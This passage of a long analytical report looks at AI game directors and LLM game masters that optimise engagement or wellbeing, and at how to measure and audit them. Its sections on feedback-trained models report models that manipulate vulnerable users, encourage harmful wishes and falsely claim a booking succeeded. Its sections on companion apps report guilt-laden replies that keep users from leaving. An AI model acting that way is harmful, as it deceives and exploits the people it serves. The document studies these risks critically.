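This is good accuracy for a survey that players answered once, but it concerns differences between people, whereas a director must predict whether a change to the game will make the same person feel more competent. The program also relied on total playing time, which was among the things that most distinguished the players it ranked highest from those it ranked lowest. A director designed to raise this estimate of need satisfaction could therefore end up increasing hours played. The method also creates a privacy problem, since a studio can use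 it to estimate feelings that players never chose to disclose.

Tastes are harder to check than questionnaire scores, because nobody can look up what a person likes. *Beyond Asking* (Lu, Yuan and Wang, 2026) avoided this problem by using artificial players in a shooting game, with four traits set in advance: how well they dodged, how keen they were to collect items, how aggressive they were, and how readily they used special abilities. A language model then read a written record of each session and estimated the traits. On 90 new sessions, the rank correlation between estimated and true traits averaged 0.70, where 1 means a perfect ordering. A conventional program trained on 210 sessions with known traits reached 0.77.

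The records listed what players could have done as well as what they did, since someone who collects nothing may dislike collecting or may never have had the chance. In the standard levels, items appeared only when enemies died, so peaceful players rarely had the chance to collect any, and the correlation for collecting was 0.43. On a level that supplied items directly, it rose to 0.92. Similarly, a studio can't learn from telemetry which players would like to stop at midnight if its game never offers a good stopping point.

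Lu and colleagues also used the estimated traits to set the difficulty. Four of five artificial players survived their level, the same number as when their true traits set the difficulty. None survived when another player's profile set it. Each result comes from a single run. In a pilot with 12 people, levels based on behaviour led to higher scores than levels based on a questionnaire, but the scores were the language model's own estimates of each player's ability, so they don't show whether anyone enjoyed the levels more.

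The way people play can also differ from their self-image. In their survey of game AI, Luo and colleagues describe a study in which play data predicted the styles that researchers had defined but not the styles players saw in themselves.

### Asking during play

*An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being* (Vuorre, Magnusson and colleagues, 2023) describes the research edition of *PowerWash Simulator*, probably the largest attempt to ask players how they feel while they are playing a commercial game. Over 222 days, 11,080 adult volunteers took part. At most six times an hour, the game paused and showed one of six questions at random. One was "How are you feeling right now?", answered on a slider from "Very bad" to "Very good". Players could skip any question, and they unlocked a cosmetic item for every 12 they answered.

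The answers went straight to the researchers, and the game's developer, FuturLab, had no access to them. A studio could keep this protection if it only needed the average answer for each version of its game, but not if it wanted a director to respond to one person's mood. In FuturLab's *PowerWash Simulator Research Edition produces the world's largest data set*, the programmer who built the questions into the game calls the chance to measure players' wellbeing "invaluable".

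In *Affective uplift during video game play*, Vuorre, Ballou and colleagues (2024) compared players' moods at the start of a session with their moods later on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average player's mood rose by 0.034 during play, mostly in the first 15 minutes. They estimate that about 72 percent of similar players would feel some improvement. The study had no comparison group, so part of the gain may come from sitting down to relax. In the University of Oxford's *New study reveals positive mood changes during video game play* (2024), the researchers call for randomized trials comparing play with other leisure activities and caution that one unusual game may not represent the rest.

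If a whole session goes with a gain of 0.034, a director that adjusts one part of the game will probably have a smaller effect. Suppose it adds 0.01, and that individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.15 (both figures invented). A common rule of thumb gives the number of answers needed under each version of the game for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference:

16 × 0.15² / 0.01² = 3,600.

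A popular game could collect 7,200 answers in a weekend, one from each player. A single player who answered once a day would need almost 20 years to give as many. Even if the director's effect on that player were five times larger, detecting it would take 288 days. Questions can therefore show which version of a game suits players in general long before they show which version suits a particular player.

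### Faces, voices and heart rates

Bodily signals could give a continuous reading without interrupting players, but collecting them is intrusive. *REVELIO* (2025) recorded people's heart activity, sweat, eye movements and faces in a controlled room to estimate their mental workload while they played *Overcooked!* and *Hogwarts Legacy*. At home, a camera would also film anyone who walked past.

The readings are also rough. In *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026), people watched video clips while sensors recorded signals from their skin and heart. Programs that sorted the recordings into four kinds of emotion were right 51.1 percent of the time using skin signals and 47.6 percent using heart signals. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time if the four were equally common. The researchers divided the data in a way that could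 have put the same person's recordings in both training and testing, so accuracy on a new player could be lower.

Footage of the game itself reveals much less about a player's private life. Luo and colleagues describe a study of 20 people playing *The Division 2*, in which a program used the screen and controller inputs to label ten-second stretches of play as high or low engagement. The researchers had removed stretches close to each player's average engagement. On the remaining stretches, the program's accuracy averaged 64.5 percent, or 72 percent when it also used which part of the session each stretch came from.

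Another study in the survey used the loudness of video creators' voices as a stand-in for emotion. The resulting model's output matched 13 players' judgments of which of three levels was the most intense, but it mostly moved in the opposite direction to the players' skin signals. A director that used both measures would need a way to choose between them when they conflict.

Language models can judge footage too. *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?* (Melhart, Barthet and Yannakakis, 2025) tested them on 80 minutes of shooter footage. People had watched the footage and turned a mouse wheel as their engagement rose or fell, and the models had to predict whether it rose or fell from one three-second window to the next. The best setup, using GPT-4o, averaged an F1 score of 0.60, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.5. GPT-4o is now old, but Luo and colleagues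 (2026) found similar problems when they tested three vision-language models on nine shooters. Those models' predictions were often no better than always giving the most common answer.

Better models may well fix the accuracy, but they would still predict how engaged a player looks to viewers of the footage, rather than the player's wellbeing. The viewers' instructions defined high engagement as "a feeling of tension, excitement, and readiness". A player furious at losing for the twelfth time is also tense and ready, and so could be rated as highly engaged.

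### How hard a game is and how hard it feels

Most directors adjust difficulty instead of trying to measure mood, because difficulty seems easier to measure. Objective difficulty is a player's chance of failing a task, which a studio can estimate from past attempts. Felt difficulty is the player's own judgement, which a studio can learn only by asking. Two players who each fail 70 percent of the time may disagree about how hard the level is, for example if only one of them can see what went wrong.

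The Atari pilot by Jarma Montoya and colleagues shows that the link between the two can change from game to game. They first estimated how the difficulty setting affected players' ratings, then repeated the estimate accounting for the player's score. In the boxing game, the effect of harder settings on players' sense of mastery was no longer clear once the analysis included the score. Players seem to have judged their mastery by their score, so a director could use the score as a guide.

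In *Turmoil*, a game about shooting aliens, players found harder settings more challenging regardless of their score. Including the score in the analysis reduced the estimated effect only slightly, from 1.87 to 1.68. Players who watched recordings of their own sessions explained that they had often ignored the score and judged difficulty by how many enemies were on screen. A director that relied on the score would have misjudged how challenging they found the game. This was a small pilot with two-minute rounds, so it can't establish how common either pattern is. The team also recorded brain activity and eye movements but has not yet compared them with players' reports.

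Even a perfect measure of felt difficulty would not measure enjoyment. Guo, Thawonmas and Ren (2024), in *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design*, note that DDA has improved players' experience only some of the time and criticize the field's "unhealthy reliance on Flow theory". They want designers to choose a goal first, then set the difficulty to serve it. Deterding and Cutting's experiment supports the criticism, since players' experience did not reliably peak against the evenly matched opponent. Deterding and Cutting add that flow theory is too vague to test rigorously, and suggest that novelty and a sense of progress may matter more.

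How a director creates a challenge may matter as much as how hard the challenge is. In a four-week study of 171 people in an online role-playing game, players found fights more intrinsically motivating when opponents copied the player's tactics than when the game only adjusted the opponents' strength (Smeddinck, *Long-term motivation effects of deep player behavior models for dynamic difficulty adjustment*). A director that recorded only the win rate could fail to distinguish these two kinds of fight.

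### What happens when the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. A director can run into this problem just by choosing whichever of many options scores best on the measure, even if no one cheats.

Suppose a studio wants to find which of 100 versions of its director makes players happiest, so it asks players to rate their wellbeing from 0 to 10. The versions' true average ratings differ only slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Individual answers vary much more, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The studio tries each version on 1,000 players, and 3 percent of them answer, which was the highest response rate for any game in the seven-publisher study of playing time.

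The average of 30 answers has a typical error of 2/√30 ≈ 0.37 points, which is larger than the real differences between policies. The measured scores therefore spread out with a standard deviation of

√(0.2² + 0.37²) ≈ 0.42.

The highest of 100 normally distributed numbers is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above their mean. The winning policy will therefore score about 1.04 points higher than a typical one. But real differences account for only 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.37²), or about 23 percent, of the variance in the scores, so the winner's real advantage is about 0.24 points. The rest of its lead comes from luck, because a policy that happens to draw cheerful respondents is more likely to win.

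| Players given each policy | Answers per policy | Winner's apparent advantage | Winner's real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 1.04 | 0.24 |
| 3,333 | 100 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 13,333 | 400 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 33,333 | 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

With perfect information, the studio could gain about 0.50 points. Retesting the winner on new players would show its real advantage, but would not recover a better policy that lost the first round by chance.

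More answers don't help if the policy changes who is there to answer. Imagine 700 contented players who rate their wellbeing at 7, and 300 unhappy ones who rate it at 3. The average is 5.8. A new policy makes everyone who stays 0.2 points less happy, and it annoys 200 of the unhappy players so much that they quit. The average among those who remain is

(700 × 6.8 + 100 × 2.8) / 800 = 6.3.

The average score has risen from 5.8 to 6.3, although every remaining player feels worse, because the 200 players who left had rated their lives at 3. If they still do, the average for the original thousand has fallen to 5.64. If they are glad to be rid of the game and now rate their lives at 5, it has risen to 6.04. The studio can't tell which happened unless it asks them.

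### Making the score harder to fool

The simplest protection is for the studio to survey every player it assigned to a policy, including those who have quit, and to keep the timing of the questions out of the director's control. Otherwise the director could learn to ask just after a win, or to arrange a win just before asking.

Using several measures also helps when their errors differ, as the conflicting results of the *Nightingale* test showed. Asking the same 30 volunteers five questions helps much less, because the same people are missing from all five sets of answers.

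Asking players the next day whether their time was well spent can catch regret that a mood rating misses. Someone may feel excellent at 1 a.m. and wish the next morning that they had gone to bed. The question also comes closer to measuring how well players think gaming fits their lives, and Ballou and colleagues linked a better perceived fit to higher wellbeing. But fewer people will answer the next day, and a director that improved players' answers might not improve their wellbeing.

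A ceiling on harm can work with a less accurate measure than a target can, but it can still fail if the director keeps trying new policies. If each harmful policy has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, after 14 such policies it is more likely than not that at least one has passed (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) apply such a rule in *PREFER*, which uses language models to rewrite the rules of card games for five invented types of player, such as a "Thrill Seeker". The system accepts the first change that improves a chosen part of the experience by a set amount and also raises the predicted preference score. It doesn't search for the highest score, which reduces the kind of inflation shown in the worked example. Language models playing the five characters rated the new games 9.2 percent higher than those from the best alternative method. No person played the games,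 so the gain may reflect only what those models tend to rate highly.

The research edition of *PowerWash Simulator* used several of these protections, including asking random questions and hiding the answers from the developer. It showed that thousands of players will report their mood during a commercial game. But it didn't change the game in response to their answers, so it didn't test whether the measure would stay accurate if a director optimized for it.

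### How accurate is accurate enough?

Whether a warning signal is accurate enough depends on what the director does with it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 players are at risk, and a model flags 80 percent of them but also flags 20 percent of the others. It flags 24 players who are at risk and 194 who are not, so only 11 percent of its warnings are right. That is good enough if the director just stops showing flagged players bonuses that expire at midnight, because the 194 lose very little and the 24 may be spared real harm.

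It is nowhere near enough for locking people out of the game. For nine in ten of those warnings to be right, the model could wrongly flag no more than about 3 of the 970 other players, or 0.3 percent. A studio would also have to test whether the model predicts actual harm. The models described above predict need satisfaction, tastes, emotions or excitement, and a player can be excited while being harmed.

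An objective needs more, because the director acts on every small difference in the score. In the example with 100 policies, the studio achieves a share of the possible gain equal to the correlation between the policies' measured and real effects. That correlation is 0.48 with 30 answers per policy and 0.89 with 400. About 0.9 is a reasonable standard, and meeting it at a 3 percent response rate would take more than 13,000 players per policy. A large game could do this when comparing a few versions of its director over several months.

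A director's measure of wellbeing must correlate with how the director's own changes affect players' wellbeing, and only a randomized experiment can establish that. Accurately ranking different players by how competent they feel doesn't show that a model can measure those effects.

Random errors in a wellbeing measure mostly reduce the benefit of optimizing it, but systematic errors can harm players. If a model counts long hours as a sign of satisfaction, a director will lengthen sessions, and its score will keep rising whether or not players are happier. To catch this, the studio needs a second measure that the director never optimizes, such as a next-morning survey of a random sample of players. If the director's score rises while the survey results stay flat, the director is no longer improving wellbeing.

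By this standard, people can already use wellbeing as an objective when choosing between whole versions of a game, if they are willing to run large experiments and wait for the results. But no published model comes close to predicting accurately enough how a minute-to-minute adjustment will affect one player's wellbeing, so a director making such adjustments should use its estimates to decide when to ease off.

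## What changes when the game master is a language model

Most of the directors described so far choose from a list that people wrote, such as a hundred arrangements of a puzzle board or 101 quests. An LLM game master writes its next move in ordinary language, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do. In Thue and Bulitko's notation, designers can no longer write out β, the set of changes they permit. They have to describe the set in instructions or check each change as the model proposes it.

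### How an LLM game master works

The simplest AI game master is a language model with a prompt, which is text describing the world, the characters, the tone and the rules. Each turn, the game sends the model this prompt, the story so far and what the player just typed, and the model writes what happens next. It can respond to actions no designer thought of, but it loses track of facts. *Towards Self-Evolving Narrative Systems* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a game master of this kind against a more structured one. In the simple version, a player killed an enemy and then typed that the enemy was only injured, and a character called Ifan believed it.

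Developers deal with this by moving parts of the job out of the model. Long stories outgrow what a model can read at once, so many systems replace older scenes with summaries. A summary can drop a detail that matters later, such as a promise to an ally. A separate record of the game's state avoids this by storing who is alive, what the player is carrying and which promises are outstanding. Luo and colleagues describe a language model that coached players through a series of competitive matches. When it worked from a prompt alone, human checkers judged 20 percent of sessions accurate about the state of the game. When fixed rules drew on a structured record, the checkers judged 83.5 percent accurate.

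The platform built by Clerc and colleagues checks every change against such a record. It stores the world as three-part facts, such as (wolf, is in, forest). Each action has a set of preconditions, a set of facts it adds and a set it deletes. If the preconditions hold in the current world *w*, the new world is

*w*′ = (*w* \ *Del*) ∪ *Add*.

Suppose the player is the hunter in a version of Little Red Riding Hood and types "I shoot the wolf". The language model might match this to an action that requires a gun and a living wolf in the same place as the hunter. If the wolf is still in the forest and the hunter is at the cottage, nothing happens, however well the player argues.

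This protection has a gap when no existing action fits the player's command, because the language model then writes a new action, including its preconditions. If a player types "I persuade the wolf to give up meat", the check enforces conditions that the model has just made up. Designers could narrow the gap by naming facts that no new action may change.

A planner that oversees the other components can restart a stalled story. For example, if the hunter kills the wolf too early, the events that should follow can't happen. In one version of the platform, the planner then uses a language model to suggest plausible next events, simulates continuations and inserts a sequence that leads towards an ending. Across 100 sessions with a language model standing in for the player, 80 percent of stories reached an ending, compared with 52 percent without the planner. But the manager carried out 27 percent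 of the player's proposals unchanged, compared with 44 percent without the planner.

### A game master that rewrites its own instructions

The structured system that Sun and colleagues built keeps an author's plot in charge. They wrote nine scenes based on the prison escape in *Divinity: Original Sin 2*, and a language model expanded these into branches before play began. During play, a program turns the player's words into a list of numbers **p**, does the same for each prepared branch **n**, and computes their cosine similarity,

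*S* = (**p** · **n**) / (‖**p**‖ ‖**n**‖),

which is close to 1 when two texts are alike. If the best match scores at least 0.70, the game uses the prepared branch. Between 0.40 and 0.70, the language model writes a new one, and below 0.40 the player keeps exploring the current scene.

The system learns between rounds of play. Players rate the story's coherence, the characters' consistency and their own influence from 1 to 5, and add comments. A second language model looks for recurring problems in this feedback and the logs, then edits the prompts. The game master's underlying model stays the same. In one example, players find a character called Fane erratic, so the second model adds an instruction that he is fiercely loyal to his village.

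Twelve people tested the system: ten experienced role-players and two professional designers. Compared with fixed prompts, the revised ones raised average coherence from 3.9 to 4.2 and consistency from 4.3 to 4.6, both statistically significant increases. Players' sense of influence rose from 3.3 to 3.5, which was not statistically significant. The number who complained of unclear endings fell from seven to three.

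That drop is less convincing than it looks, because complaints about the version with fixed prompts varied just as much between the two halves of the study. Seven players complained of unclear endings in this comparison, but only three did when the same version was compared with the simple game master. The same 12 people also took part throughout, so the prompts may have become suited to their tastes.

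Sun and colleagues acknowledge that similarity scores make the system's decisions harder to audit than explicit labels for what a player means would. The scores can't reliably distinguish a refusal from a postponement, so "I won't help you" and "I'll help you later" may lead to the same scene. The edited prompts are easier to inspect because a person can read every changed line.

Here the objective is the players' ratings. If a studio used minutes played instead, the second model might find in the logs that players stay longer when Fane begs them not to leave, and add begging to his instructions.

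### What older directors could not do

EA's director assigned zero further rounds to the last level, because the content ran out there. A language model can always write another scene, so the studio has less reason to delay a player's win. But the player also loses the ending, which is a natural time to stop. Designers can restore the ending. *GenQuest* (Wang, Labib and colleagues, 2025) describes a text adventure for English learners in which a model first writes an outline with a set number of milestones and several possible endings. Every story ends at one of them.

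A language model game master can also try to persuade players by answering their objections and trying another argument if the first one fails. Earlier researchers had to build special systems to apply a few persuasion techniques, such as appeals to scarcity or expertise.

Players may also grow attached to characters who answer them. In *Prompting Destiny*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a role-playing game in which players guide a child prince whose lines come from GPT-4. One of the 12 players "began to worry about the prince's feelings, not how to win". The study had no comparison group, so a prince with scripted lines might have had the same effect. Caring about a character is one of the pleasures of fiction, but a studio could exploit it by having the prince ask the player to stay up late playing or to buy him a coat in the game.

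The same game used a second language model to assess players' choices in the background. Yang and colleagues withheld the scores during play so that people wouldn't chase points, and showed a summary at the end. A commercial game could use the same method to build a profile that players never see. That profile could be detailed, because people who can type whatever they like disclose things that a count of failed levels would not reveal, such as a real divorce they mention to an innkeeper in the game.

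A language model can also have an objective that nobody at the studio chose. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* cites evidence that this training may contribute to flattery and to agreeing with whatever users believe. A game master with that tendency may let a player talk their way past every guard, even if the studio instructs it to run a hard game. EA's engineers could read their director's objective in its code, but a studio that licenses a language model has to test it to discover tendencies that the studio's prompt doesn't specify.

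### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, had optimized conversation for engagement by 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains the method. The researchers labelled each reply in past chats by whether the user went on talking, then trained a small model to predict that label. When a user sent a new message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and the user saw only the one that the small model scored highest.

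The company also tried a scoring model that predicted whether users would accept a reply without pressing the button for a different one, and another that predicted both outcomes. It tested each model on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with users who received replies that no scoring model had selected.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in average chat length | Change in retention on day 30 |
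|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

When Irvine and colleagues selected replies to prolong the chat, they got the longest chats but the smallest gain in retention. A reply can keep someone typing because it is confusing or unfinished, whereas asking for a different reply is a fairly direct sign of dissatisfaction. The result supports defenders of engagement who want studios to measure it over a long period. It doesn't show that the people who came back were better off, because the researchers took longer chats and repeat visits as signs of enjoyment.

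The chatbot was tiny by current standards, but the selection method works with any language model. A game could generate four versions of each scene and show the one most likely to keep the player typing. The result should apply best to games that are mostly conversation with characters, and less well to games with puzzles, fights and endings, where players have other reasons to continue.

### Choosing replies that people approve of

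Optimizing for approval can harm users even when they say they like the result. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* tested this by training models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In a setting that resembled therapy, some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful wishes, such as a return to drugs. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage those wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

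Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the behaviour. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. In a travel-booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely telling users that a failed booking had gone through, but the model learned to talk them out of booking instead.

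The simulated conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. A game master talks to the same player for weeks, so it would have more evidence about which players respond to pressure. A studio that ran only standard tests on its characters could miss the problem.

### When the player says goodbye

Suppose the tired player at midnight types "I should go to bed" to a character instead of closing a puzzle. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond to such goodbyes. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a character and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies used guilt, neediness, curiosity or similar pressure to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz, and was 26.5 percent on Character.AI.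 The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this.

The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, and randomly assigned the reply each person got. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

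| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

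Hinting that there was something left to say kept people longest and did not detectably harm the app's reputation. A director that ranked replies by messages sent would choose this hint, and fear of losing users would not deter the studio. But in a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity without raising enjoyment, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave, and that many kept replying out of politeness.

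The participants were paid, each experiment covered a single session, and the largest effect was less than a minute and a half. Nobody checked whether people slept less or came back the next day. The app audit doesn't prove that any company trained its characters to cling, since a model imitating melodramatic fiction could produce the same lines.

A prince who grabs the hunter's arm as the hunter leaves the castle may be good drama, but this is harder to defend when the person playing the hunter wants to close the game. Designers can instruct the game master to treat a player's real goodbye as outside the story, and have a person or a second model check that it follows the instruction.

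### What happened at Character.AI

Character.AI let users talk to invented characters as friends, therapists and romantic partners, and many of those users were minors. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to his relationship with a character. In 2026 the company settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. The settlements ended the cases without a ruling on what caused the harm, so we can't tell from them how often such relationships are dangerous. Even so, the cases show that a studio can't assume users will treat a character as just part of a story.

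Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its business up for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The attorneys general of 42 states moved to block the sale over children's privacy. They say the data includes chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that an early version of the deal depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again. The company's privacy promises would have ended when the sale closed.

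In December a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million, partly in cash. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running under its new owner, and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal for the app also covers 21 million user accounts, and that state regulators were still objecting before a December court hearing.

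The sale shows that what players tell a character can outlast the company that collected it. A game that records its state separately from its conversations can partly address this by keeping the facts the story needs, such as an unpaid debt to the innkeeper, and deleting the conversation in which the player mentioned a divorce.

The Character.AI case applies more closely to open-ended companions than to adventures with goals and endings. Neither the settlements nor the sale shows what the company trained its models to optimize.

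### How far a model developer's rules reach

Some companies that make language models publish rules for how the models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A rule against encouraging dependence could protect players in every game built on a model, if training made the model follow it reliably. But the studio still decides what to build around the model. Chai added its scoring system to a freely available language model and used it to choose among four candidate replies. Even if all four complied with a developer's rule, the scoring system could still pick the one most likely to keep a lonely player up late.

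A studio therefore still has to decide what its game master should pursue, even if the model's developer has its own rules. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply more broadly than those rules, since its off switches wouldn't depend on which model a studio used.

### What players could gain

AI Dungeon comes closest to a full LLM game master among the commercial games that Luo and colleagues describe. It continues an adventure from whatever the player types. Larger games have given language models more limited roles. *Fortnite* let players talk to Darth Vader, and the shooter *PUBG* ran a public test of an AI teammate called Ally from 17 June to 1 July 2026. Ally's language model steers a faster program that handles the action. Among the players surveyed, positive answers about recommending Ally exceeded negative ones by 25 percentage points. This suggests that players liked it, but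 there was no comparison group.

Controlled studies of smaller games suggest that free conversation has benefits and drawbacks. Luo and colleagues describe one in which 130 players either typed freely and got generated replies or chose from prepared options and got scripted ones. Those who typed felt more autonomous but found the game more demanding, harder to use and less trustworthy, and their overall experience was about the same. In another study, 72 players of a farming game enjoyed it more and felt more autonomous when characters responded to what they had done, and also when generated items worked in the game. The benefit may depend more on whether the conversation affects the game than on how much a character can say.

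Language models could also open games to people who struggle to read ordinary game text. *GenQuest* shows each learner the same passage at six levels of English, then writes the rest of the story at the level they choose. Players can highlight any phrase for an explanation. After five days, nine Chinese students knew an average of 13.4 of 20 words they had looked up. There was no comparison group, so they might have learned as much from a graded reader, but few publishers could afford to print every story at six levels.

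Unlike a puzzle game, a game master can also steer the story to a stopping point when the player wants one. If a player says they want to stop in 15 minutes, it can bring the party to an inn, settle the quarrel with the innkeeper and leave a short summary for the next evening. It doesn't need to estimate the player's wellbeing, because the player has said what they want. None of the studies above tested an instruction to do this, although a studio could add one to the prompt in a few minutes.

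### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would keep the language model, characters and plot the same and vary only how the game chooses its replies. One group of players would get the first reply the model writes. Another would get the reply most likely to prolong the conversation, as at Chai. A third would get replies selected by a model trained on whether earlier players were glad the next morning that they had played. A fourth would play a human-written version of the story. In each of the first three groups, half the players would get a game master that offers stopping points and accepts a goodbye.

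The groups would have to be large, because the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose 2 percent of players of the written version report serious harm, such as repeatedly losing sleep or neglecting friends for a character, and researchers want to detect a rise to 3 percent. The rule of thumb used earlier for mood ratings gives

16 × 0.025 × 0.975 / 0.01² = 3,900

answers per group. If only 3 percent of players respond, that means 130,000 players in each group, which limits the full experiment to popular games. Researchers should also recruit people who are lonely or already struggle to stop playing, with their consent and with support available, since an ordinary sample would contain few of them.

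A design's benefits would outweigh its risks if its players were more often glad they had played than players of the written story were, and if serious harm was no more common, even among the people most at risk. If harm rose only when the game chose replies to prolong conversation, studios could drop that objective and keep the game master. If harm rose in every group with a language model, including those whose games offered stopping points, attachment to the characters would be a likely cause, and changing the objective would not be enough.

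## How to audit what a director optimizes

Activision has said that spending plays no part in Call of Duty's matchmaking, but players can't check this. Even an honest statement about a director's objective may cover only its reward code, the part of the program that turns telemetry into a score. The code can also be misleading, for example if a variable named "satisfaction" holds a prediction of who will log in tomorrow. The studio also keeps revising the director, so what it optimizes depends partly on which revisions the studio retains.

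A studio might build a director to increase players' enjoyment, test 40 changes to it in a year, and keep every change that brings in more money.

| Effect on enjoyment | Effect on income | Changes tested | Changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 12 | 12 |
| Up | Down | 10 | 0 |
| Down | Up | 8 | 8 |
| Down | Down | 10 | 0 |

The reward code still refers only to enjoyment, and 12 of the 20 changes the team kept increased it. But in all 18 cases where enjoyment and income conflicted, the team chose income. Auditors should focus on these conflicts, because a change that raises both doesn't show which one the studio wanted.

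Staff targets affect which changes people propose. Runge explains that product managers and marketers usually own a game's experiments, while analysts supply the methods. If a product manager's bonus depends on this month's income, a change that would reduce that income may never be tested and so never appear in the experiment log. Auditors therefore need to see the targets as well as the code and the log.

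### Accounts that differ in one way

An outsider who can see none of this can still compare how a game treats different players. The auditor opens several accounts, has a script play them all with the same strategy, and varies one trait at random:

- To look like someone about to quit, an account plays fewer rounds each day and then stays away for a while.
- To look like a big spender, it buys boosters early on.
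- To test the effect of the hour, it plays at 3 a.m. instead of 3 p.m.

The auditor then compares win rates, offers, prices and dialogue across the accounts. All the accounts should play over the same days, because otherwise the auditor could mistake a weekend event for a response to the player.

Auditors may have to spend real money to see some of the offers made to big spenders. The Korean news report *“300% 효과에 혹해”…게임 ‘현질’, 법 개정에도 남은 숙제* (허, 2026) quotes a player who buys when a pop-up promises a "300% effect" for one hour only, then sees a "3000% effect" offer for buyers and buys again. An account that never spends would not see the second offer.

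The puzzle-game trial with 330,000 players gives an idea of how much play a test needs. On their first day in the trial, players won 36.8 percent of rounds on ordinary boards and 50.9 percent with the director. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs about

7.85 × (0.368 × 0.632 + 0.509 × 0.491) / (0.509 − 0.368)² ≈ 190

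rounds from each kind of account. (The 7.85 follows from the 80 and 5 percent.) At two minutes a round, that takes a little over six hours for each kind. The auditor should spread the rounds across several accounts, since rounds on one account tend to resemble each other.

But an auditor could easily have missed this director. It helped only players who had passed level 20 and then played fewer than 20 rounds in a week, so an auditor who played on a new account for an hour would not have seen it. The company also gave it to only about 42 percent of those players. An eligible account would have had a 58 percent chance of not getting it, and there was a 7 percent chance that none of five eligible accounts would get it.

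AI playtesters could get accounts that far. Luo and colleagues describe TITAN, a language-model tester that succeeded in 95 of 100 runs in two commercial online role-playing games and found four previously unknown bugs. In *Battlefield 2042* and *Dead Space*, EA used trained agents for difficult navigation and scripted bots for other tasks. Some testers imitate different styles of play, so they reach parts of a game that a program trying only to win would skip. Developers built these tools to find faults such as missing textures and broken quests. A director that gives spenders harder levels may contain no such fault, so auditors would have to add the comparison between accounts.

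Language models can also imitate customers, as in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Łajewska and Mansour, 2026), which gave models personas built from months of anonymized behaviour and used them to predict the results of experiments on users. Such personas could make test accounts more realistic, but they are a poor guide to how a director affects real people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews research in which models resembled people on average but became more predictable as they grew more capable. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) cites similar findings about opinions, which varied far less among simulated people than among real ones. The players who most need an audit are unusual, such as the few who can't stop playing, and a simulation that reproduces the average may leave them out.

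### Records from real players

Players can donate their own records, as they did for *Open Play*, but that project lost many potential participants and much detail. Ballou and colleagues screened 34,922 people to find 2,544 who qualified and had recently played on an account they could link. Of those, 1,978 answered a survey. Nintendo shared sessions only for games it had published or co-published. Microsoft replaced the titles of Xbox games with random codes. Steam provided hourly totals, and phones only daily ones.

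Screen recordings and purchase receipts donated by players would also show which boards, prices and dialogue the game gave each of them. But donors are unlikely to be typical, since players who feel cheated have more reason to donate. The records are therefore better for finding out what a director can do than for estimating how often it does it.

Complaints from people who have played a game for hundreds of hours can cover parts of it that an inspector will never reach, but players can also mistake an unlucky streak for manipulation. South Korea's relief centre for loot box buyers received 609 complaints in its first three months (문, 2026, *'출범 3개월' 게임위 확률형 피해구제센터…609건 피해 접수*).

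### What loot box audits caught and missed

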